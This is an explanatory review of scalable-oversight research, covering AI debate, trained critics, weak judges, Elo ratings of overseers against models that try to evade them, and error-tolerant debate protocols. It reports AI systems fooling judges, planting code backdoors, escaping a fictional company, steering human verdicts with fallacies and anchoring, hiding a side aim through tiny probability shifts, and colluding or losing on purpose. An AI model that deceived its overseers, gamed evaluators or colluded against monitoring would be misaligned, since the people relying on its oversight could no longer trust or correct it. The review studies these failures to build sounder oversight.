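The starting points also differed. The other study used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that could already solve most of the study's problems, which came from MATH, an easier collection. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the researchers had to limit the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments), which left it something to relearn. DeepMind's agent could reason at length and had harder problems to learn from, and its critic had a word limit. With so many differences, nobody can say how much each contributed to the different outcomes.

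### Whether the critic has to learn

The theory of debate assumes that both players play well, so training the critic ought to matter. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 without training any models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every pair. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the solver picked the best of, say, ten solutions and the critic picked the best of ten critiques.

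When solutions were selected by the judge's score alone, accuracy on programming problems and formal proofs fell as the selection became stricter. Adding an ordinary critique reduced this decline, but selecting the strongest critique made almost no further difference. Adding a rebuttal helped on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, critics that didn't learn did no better than the baseline, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that training the critic and the agent together is essential. Both results could be right, because picking the best of ten or twenty solutions is a much weaker search than a long training run, and an agent may need a long run to find a fixed critic's blind spots. Arcadia Alignment also suggests this explanation. Its main analysis covered only 28 questions.

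### What the judge has to be able to do

A critic helps only if the judge can use what it says. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how well judges labelled solutions as right or wrong, with no training involved. In the baseline, called consultancy, the solver argued for its own solution unopposed. In debate, a critic could agree or disagree. The paper scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

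| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge did its own checking (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the instructions | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
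| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |

The last column covers a sample of the verdicts the judge got right. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Because the stronger critics were always paired with judges that checked objections, the experiment can't show which factor matters more. Five pairings are also too few to establish a rule.

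Rebuttals did not improve the judge's accuracy here, but they helped DeepMind's handicapped judge during training. Elasky and colleagues' critic was free to agree and had never been trained to win, so there was less bluffing for a rebuttal to expose, which may explain the difference.

In an update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues describe the pattern as a minimum capability the judge needs before debate helps. That is a problem for anyone hoping to use debate to supervise an agent far more capable than its judge.

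People may use debates better than weak AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Each person chose between two statements, read material from Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a single advocate's argument, but that difference could be due to chance. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could also be due to chance.

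The people did improve, but guessing between the two statements would be right half the time. Their initial accuracy was also low partly because the study was designed so that about half of them would hold a mistaken belief. And the debaters hadn't trained against human judges, whereas DeepMind's debaters had trained against the judges they faced.

### Rating overseers and the models they oversee

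All these experiments use particular pairs of models. Engels and colleagues tried to predict how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows between the overseer, which they call the Guard, and the model trying to defeat it, which they call the Houdini. Each model played both roles against many others and received a separate Elo rating for each role. The researchers then compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

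They expect the relationship to have three stages. A model with a general rating below *g*₁ can't play the game properly, so its oversight rating stays at a minimum, *E*₁. Above *g*₁, the oversight rating is

*E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁)

where *g* is the general rating and α is the number of oversight points gained for each general point. At some higher level the model plays as well as anyone can, and the rating stops rising. They tested this on a simplified form of Nim in which players count to 21. The models wrote programs to play it, and the better models' programs used the winning strategy.

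The researchers then applied the method to four games. These are the estimated success rates when the overseen model's general rating is 400 points above the overseer's:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Help a group of villagers find the one secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that another model has put in a program | 10.0% |
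| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate scores far higher than the others largely because a judge that picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time, so at this gap the judge contributes almost nothing. The trend in Debate is more encouraging, since better judges did better while better debaters were no more successful at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, better attackers gained more than better overseers did, mainly because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better.

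The success rates account for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Suppose the target is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability, an overseer has a 200-point advantage in the game over a model of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game for both sides. In a single step, the overseer is 300 points behind and wins 15% of the time. With two steps of 250 points, the overseer is only 50 points behind in each and wins each 43% of the time, but oversight succeeds only if both are won, which happens 18% of the time. With three equal steps, the overseer is slightly ahead in each, but the chance of winning all three is 16%. Two steps are therefore best in this example, but oversight still fails 82% of the time.

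The calculation assumes that the stages are independent and that the fitted lines continue beyond the models tested. The Houdinis also followed instructions to misbehave and had not been trained to beat a particular Guard. Such training can produce an advantage that ratings don't reflect. The adversary trained to beat KataGo loses to human amateurs, so its results against ordinary players would not have predicted its wins against KataGo.

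### Letting the models settle their disagreement

A weak judge that can't follow a debate might do better if the stronger models work out the answer together, as *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) proposes. Two models that disagree look for the crux, the specific step or premise that divides them. After each round, each model either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds. The judge then reads the discussion and gives its own answer.

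They used 620 difficult questions on which exactly one of the two models had been right at first. The average results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads two independent arguments | 57.0% |
| Models resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |
| The better of the two models, alone | 64.6% |

Resolving the disagreement beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons, but on average it did not beat simply trusting the better model. Results varied by model pair. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, discussion reached 67.6%, compared with 64.9% for the better model alone. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it reached 56.5%, compared with 64.4%.

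Jiang and colleagues also prove that discussion gives a sufficiently weak judge at least the accuracy of debate. The theorem needs four assumptions.

1. One of the two original answers is correct.
2. The models follow their instructions, and their confidence is a good guide to whether they are right.
3. The judge nearly always accepts an answer on which the models agree.
4. When the models disagree, the weaker the judge is, the closer its choice comes to a coin flip.

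Let *c* be the probability that the models end up agreeing on the correct answer, *w* the probability that they agree on the wrong one, and *d* the probability that they still disagree. For a very weak judge, discussion gives an accuracy of about *c* + *d*/2. Debate never ends in agreement, so its accuracy is about 1/2. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, discussion does better exactly when *c* is greater than *w*. The theorem therefore depends on honest discussion leading to the truth more often than to error, which the second assumption makes plausible.

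That assumption is hard to make about an agent that is training against its judge. In the experiments, the judge accepted the models' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. If a developer rewarded both models whenever this judge accepted their answer, the models could learn to agree immediately on any answer. In debate, by contrast, at least one player gains by exposing the other's mistake. Jiang and colleagues tested their method only on models that had finished training, and they warn of "agreement traps", in which the models settle on a wrong answer. The method seems better suited to getting advice from models that a developer already trusts.

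The results also varied with the judge. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, discussion was 6.3 points better than debate with the weakest judges, but debate was about 3 points better with stronger ones. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a judge can benefit from a critic's claims only if it can check them.

### What a short run can show about a lasting lead

An experiment on checkable tasks can show that a protocol fails, but a success shows only that it worked with one judge, on one kind of task and for one length of training. DeepMind's experiment showed a failure when the unrestricted critic beat its judge.

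The gap in that experiment was also small, since the judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems and the agent peaked at 74.7% under debate. To see whether an advantage lasts, researchers would have to train a series of stronger agents against the same judge and measure how quickly its verdicts got worse. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran a small version of such a test, without critics, using 12 pairings of agents and judges on school mathematics. Judges that were better at recognising correct answers tended to be fooled less severely. In one comparison, the judge with the larger lead over its agent failed after about 26 steps, while a stronger judge with a smaller lead lasted about 90. This suggests that a judge's quality may matter more than its lead, but Wang found that 12 pairings were too few to separate the two effects.

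It is also unclear whether training had settled. Kenton and colleagues matched players from different points in the run and found that Alice showed no clear improvement after about 40% of it, and Bob none after about 25%, with no obvious cycling. There may have been no better strategies left to find, or training may have stopped finding them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that the existence of a winning honest strategy doesn't imply that a model can learn it.

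Mathematics may also make the judge look better than it would on other tasks, because the judge can redo a calculation when two debaters disagree. It has no comparable check for essays or research plans. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on such tasks by treating a more powerful judge's verdicts as the truth. That would catch tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but not ones that fool both, like the refusals in Liu and colleagues' study.

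## Whether staying ahead is the same as being right

A more powerful evaluator can catch tricks that fool a weaker one. But it could win every contest with its agent and still reward the wrong thing, because winning under a scoring rule doesn't show that the rule is right.

### Many standards fit the same examples

When Bricman published the oversight league in 2022, one reader objected that the process might have many end points, all consistent with the examples people supplied at the start. The proposal did not show that the process would reach one that people want.

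Suppose people supply 1,000 examples of good medical advice, all accurate and all welcome to the patients who received it. One evaluator learns to reward accuracy and another learns to reward pleasing patients. Both give every example full marks, because they disagree only about advice that is accurate but unwelcome, or welcome but false, and the examples include neither. The agent will produce both kinds during training, but the league treats the agent's work as a source of bad examples, so the evaluator never learns which kind people would reject. The second evaluator could become very hard to game by its own standard while its agent became very good at pleasing patients.

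Another reader pointed out that some goals are much easier to measure than others. It is easy to measure what makes someone press a Like button, but what that person wants depends on how you model them. The reader worried that the league would produce a capable agent specialised in some easily measured goal.

Bricman replied that the scheme divides the problem in two. He considered the first part, aligning the agent with the evaluator, manageable because the evaluator runs on a computer. The second part, aligning the evaluator with people, depends on the starting examples and the agent's increasingly subtle bad ones. As evidence for the second part, he said that GANs are trained on an objective that is easy to compute, yet their images get much closer to real photographs, which nobody can define exactly. He conceded that the images still have flaws and that he didn't know how GANs compare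 with models trained on real examples alone. He also accepted that the evaluator's lack of human input was a shortcoming, and considered letting it request more good examples from people.

The GAN analogy doesn't fully support the league. A GAN's discriminator always has correct labels, because the trainer knows which images came from a camera. At equilibrium, a similar contest might make an agent's advice indistinguishable from the 1,000 examples. But the discriminator would classify advice better than the examples as fake, and the examples don't determine what counts as good advice on new kinds of question.

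A few labels could supply the missing information, which a stronger opponent can't provide. A doctor who marks one welcome but false answer as bad rules out the evaluator that rewards pleasing patients. If 1,000 standards fit the starting examples and each new label rules out half of those that remain, ten labels leave about one. This assumes that the right standard is among the 1,000 and that the labels are correct.

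### Where debate theorems rely on people

Debate theorems also depend on correct human judgment. Li and colleagues note that all earlier theory of debate, like their own protocol, treats human judgment as a black box. Doubly-efficient debate allows people to disagree, but it then judges answers against their rate of agreement. If 75% of raters would accept a flawed study, the protocol counts 75% as the correct estimate for Alice to give.

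Li and colleagues also rely on people to confirm that the rule for combining sub-claims is valid. Suppose 66 of 99 published papers support a treatment, but most trials that found no benefit were never published. Alice could answer truthfully about every paper and still win with a false conclusion, because a majority of published papers is the wrong test of whether the treatment works.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that research on aligning AI involves many "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. AI agents doing that research could therefore produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments without trying to sabotage anything.

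### What a 5% error rate can do

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers judges who are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, when nobody knows which ones. If ε is, say, 5%, the effect on the outcome depends on who chooses the questions.

In the debate about a billion-step computation, a lying Alice chooses where to put the false step, and Bob leads the judge to it. If the judge would accept a false step in 5% of places, Alice has up to 50 million places to hide one. If she always knows a suitable place, she wins every time. If she finds such a place in half of all debates, and the judge is wrong in 5% of the others, the judge reaches the wrong verdict in 52.5% of debates.

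Random sampling can limit the damage from a judge's mistakes. In the earlier example, Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim but lies about 17 of them, so Bob's random pick has a 26% chance of finding a lie. Now suppose the judge would accept false claims about five of the papers, and Alice includes all five among her lies. Bob still has an 18% chance of picking a lie that the judge will recognise. Alice's chance of surviving 20 runs rises from 0.3% to 1.8%, which is still below 5%.

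This works only if Alice can't choose the 99 papers. If she could pick them from 10,000 papers, and the judge would accept false claims about 500 of those, she could take all 99 from the 500. Bob's random sampling would then never expose her. More runs wouldn't help, because the judge would keep making the same mistakes.

UK AISI suggests letting Bob overrule some human answers.

1. After Bob sees the question, the developer saves a copy of him, called Cliff. Cliff can say whether Bob would reject the human answer to any further question.
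2. The developer tests Cliff on randomly drawn questions to confirm that he rejects at most 5% of them.
3. Alice and Bob debate. If they reach a question that Cliff rejects, Bob can replace the human answer with his own.

With unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any 5% of questions. If the test questions are about the 99 papers, Bob can overturn four answers, so an honest Alice needs at least 54 papers on her side to keep a majority. If the test questions cover all 10,000 papers, Bob can reject 500 answers, including all 99 that matter, so an honest Alice always loses. A commenter raised the same problem with an example about whether computer programs halt.

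The guarantee depends on whether the 5% refers to the questions people normally answer or the ones trained debaters bring to them. A developer can observe the debaters' questions, but people may be much worse at answering them. Cliff would also have to work out a great deal before the debate began.

The commenter also asked how to measure ε without an answer key. One reply suggested having larger teams of experts spend more time on the questions. That would reveal mistakes caused by haste or inexperience, but not those the experts share. Another suggestion was to raise ε until the protocol stops producing useful work, then lower it a little. This finds the largest ε the protocol can tolerate, which may be smaller than the real error rate.

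### Errors that a debater can cause

A debater can also make the judge's mistakes more likely. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read AI debates about detective stories and decide which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used padding, jargon or logical fallacies, or exploited anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information received.

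These techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The 95% confidence interval was 2.9 to 14.2 points, and the study was too small to establish an effect for any single technique. Only 30% of participants could identify the side that had used one, and those participants chose that side less often than the rest did (48% against 63%). The researchers had kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

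Participants were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the speaking order was fixed within each one, so the difference may have come from some stories being harder than others.

Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work in which systematic judging errors let dishonest debaters win and diverse juries may reduce that risk. In their own experiments, weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8% before a debate to 65.3% after it. No method of combining AI judges significantly improved accuracy, even with larger groups. When judges discussed a case, correct minorities gave in to the majority more often than incorrect ones if the judges were similar, and less often if the panel was diverse.

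### A guarantee with two error rates

Zhang and colleagues include the reviewer's mistakes in their guarantee for conversations between a person and an AI. Let *q* be the highest chance that a check passes a false claim when the person carries it out correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that the person does so. In the worst case, every check that the person gets wrong passes. A false claim therefore passes one check with probability at most

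*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The person keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check divides the score by *q̄*, and a failed check sets it to zero and ends the review with a rejection. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim at or below 5%, the person accepts only once the score reaches 20. For a false claim, the score isn't expected to rise, because the risk of falling to zero balances the possible gain from passing. Such a score, starting at 1, has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, whatever the AI says.

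With *c* = 0.99 and an AI that always supplies the evidence requested, the guarantee gives these results:

| | Random check of a matrix product | Random check of a schedule with 100 requirements |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Passed checks needed | 5 | 302 |
| Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim | 95% | 5% |

The schedule does badly because a single conflict is hard to find at random, and 302 checks give a careful person many chances to make a mistake. For a real AI, the last row also depends on how often an honest AI gives usable evidence, though the limit on accepting false claims does not.

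The guarantee requires *q* to hold against every possible AI strategy. It does for the schedule, because the organiser lists all the requirements before the conversation and draws from that list. The other rate, *c*, is harder to establish because it has to hold at every point in the conversation, including when the AI presents accurate evidence in a confusing way. If someone carries out 99% of checks correctly on average but only 60% when the figures are badly laid out, an AI that always laid them out badly could get a false matrix product through five checks with probability up to 17%, compared with 3% at the average rate.

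Nobody has measured these rates for people reviewing an AI's work. Zhang and colleagues propose comparing a review of the whole claim with reviews of smaller pieces, using the same claims, tools and total time. They would record each check and, when a true claim failed, whether the evidence or the person was at fault.

Their simulations used AI models in both roles. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6.1% of them. That rose to 9.1% when they also told Sonnet that its verifier was a smaller model and asked it to keep up a convincing defence. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, Sonnet answered normally. Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong first answers without a revision and 25.0% of its right ones, so Haiku's acceptance was not evidence that an answer was correct. Haiku chose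 its own questions and had no prescribed checks, so these figures don't measure *q* or *c*.

Even when both rates are known, the guarantee covers only the formal claim. For example, a schedule can match the organiser's records and still fail because the records are out of date.

### Honest arguments with another purpose

A judge can be right about everything and still leave a debater free to pursue another aim. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater that must show a bridge is unsafe. The debater can do this truthfully while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, which nobody asked it to establish.

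In their model, the debater tries to maximise

Φ + λΨ

where Φ is 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, Ψ measures its success at the other aim, and λ is how much it cares about that aim. It considers only strategies whose average Φ is above some acceptable level. In their main example, Ψ is the amount of information that the debate reveals to the judge about a hidden fact *Q*, which has two possible values.

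Holland and colleagues apply this to the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice gives a probability for each step and a random draw turns it into a yes or no. Alice adds a small amount Δ to every probability if *Q* has one value and subtracts it if *Q* has the other. Bob objects only if her probability differs from his estimate by at least 1/(2*d*), where *d* is at least 150. They prove that if Δ is below 1/(16*d*), or about 0.0004 when *d* is 150, Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the chance that the original computation answers yes.

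These small shifts add up. Suppose the debate has 6.25 million steps, each with an honest probability of one-half, and Δ is 0.0004. The expected number of yes answers rises or falls by 2,500, depending on *Q*, while the standard deviation from chance is 1,250. Someone who knew the honest probabilities could count the yes answers and guess *Q* correctly about 98% of the time. In general, the information revealed about *Q* grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until nothing about *Q* remains hidden.

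As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge Alice's average error over the last *W* steps as well as individual errors. Averaging makes a constant shift easier to detect because random errors tend to cancel out. They prove that this catches constant shifts of 1/(*d*√*W*) or more, so a window of 300 steps is enough to catch a shift of 0.0004. Alice's chance of winning with that shift falls to at most 1 in 150, while an honest Alice with a correct answer still wins at least 60% of the time. The judge has to do more work because it must examine the whole window.

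The remedy covers only this way of leaking information. Alice could raise the odd-numbered probabilities and lower the even-numbered ones for one value of *Q*, and do the reverse for the other. Her average error would stay close to zero, but anyone who knew the pattern could still work out *Q*.

The result also measures information, which is different from influence. A bridge inspector might be glad to learn about the neglected maintenance. Holland and colleagues prove that the rules allow a second aim, but they don't test whether trained debaters would have one or whether people would be misled.

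*Unexploitable search*, an earlier proposal from UK AISI, gives a more harmful example, in which an AI gives a research team sound advice about which experiments to run but never mentions anything important that the team has overlooked. A commenter replied that an answer mentioning the omission would score higher if people could recognise the problem once someone pointed it out. Debate could help in that case, but some flaws may be too subtle for people to recognise even with a good explanation.

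The proposed remedy is another game, in which Bob secretly chooses a test for harmful answers and Alice then gives an answer. She wins if her answer passes. If it fails, Bob wins only if he can produce a passing answer that scores about as well. With unlimited computing power, Alice's best strategy is to choose among all high-scoring answers with equal probability. If every harmful answer has a harmless one of similar quality close by, at least half of her answers will be harmless.

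This could disrupt a plan that needs many coordinated choices. If a plan needs ten choices and each now has an even chance of occurring, the plan has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success. But if a single hidden fault in a program is enough to cause a disaster, a one-half chance is far too high. A commenter argued that the game might push a harmless Alice towards harmful answers. The reply was that most of Bob's tests against a harmless Alice would be unrelated to safety. The proposal's defender conceded that keeping the total chance of harm low would need a very strong assumption, and doubted that this assumption would hold for faults hidden in code.

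### Debaters that don't try to win

Bricman argued that the players in an oversight league have no reason to collude, because they can't both win a zero-sum game. This follows only if their scores are all they care about. In Holland and colleagues' notation, Bob gives up one point of Φ if he lets Alice win with a false answer. If both debaters want the same Ψ, and helping her is worth more than one point to him, his best choice is to lose on purpose. The soundness theorems for debate then give no protection, because Bob doesn't play the strategy they require. Li and colleagues' protocol is less vulnerable to this when the rule is a majority vote, since a short program with no aims can take Bob's place.

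Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs try their hardest to win, and that models that are already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. They would therefore begin debate training with models that aren't misaligned enough to collude. Training then rewards Bob for exposing Alice's mistakes, which should keep collusion from developing. They wouldn't use debate to monitor a model they distrusted until they had trained it this way.

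But training can reinforce an attack on Alice only if Bob sometimes makes one. *Unexploitable search* warns that players who share misaligned goals might avoid trying the behaviour that training would reward. In DeepMind's experiment, one model played both debaters, so any misaligned goal it had could have influenced both sides.

Some evidence suggests that models will cooperate secretly against other players. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) offered 12 models a private communication channel or secret strategic hints in two four-player games. The researchers told each model that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players, and that the model was free to refuse. Ten models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, but both often accepted when a neutral description left out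 the unfairness. With that description, Claude accepted the private channel every time and the hints 49% of the time.

In those games, two players who colluded could gain while the other two lost. A debate has only two players, so one of them loses reward if they collude, and the experiment doesn't show that a model would collude despite that loss. It does suggest that a debater that doesn't collude in one test might do so when the same offer is worded differently.
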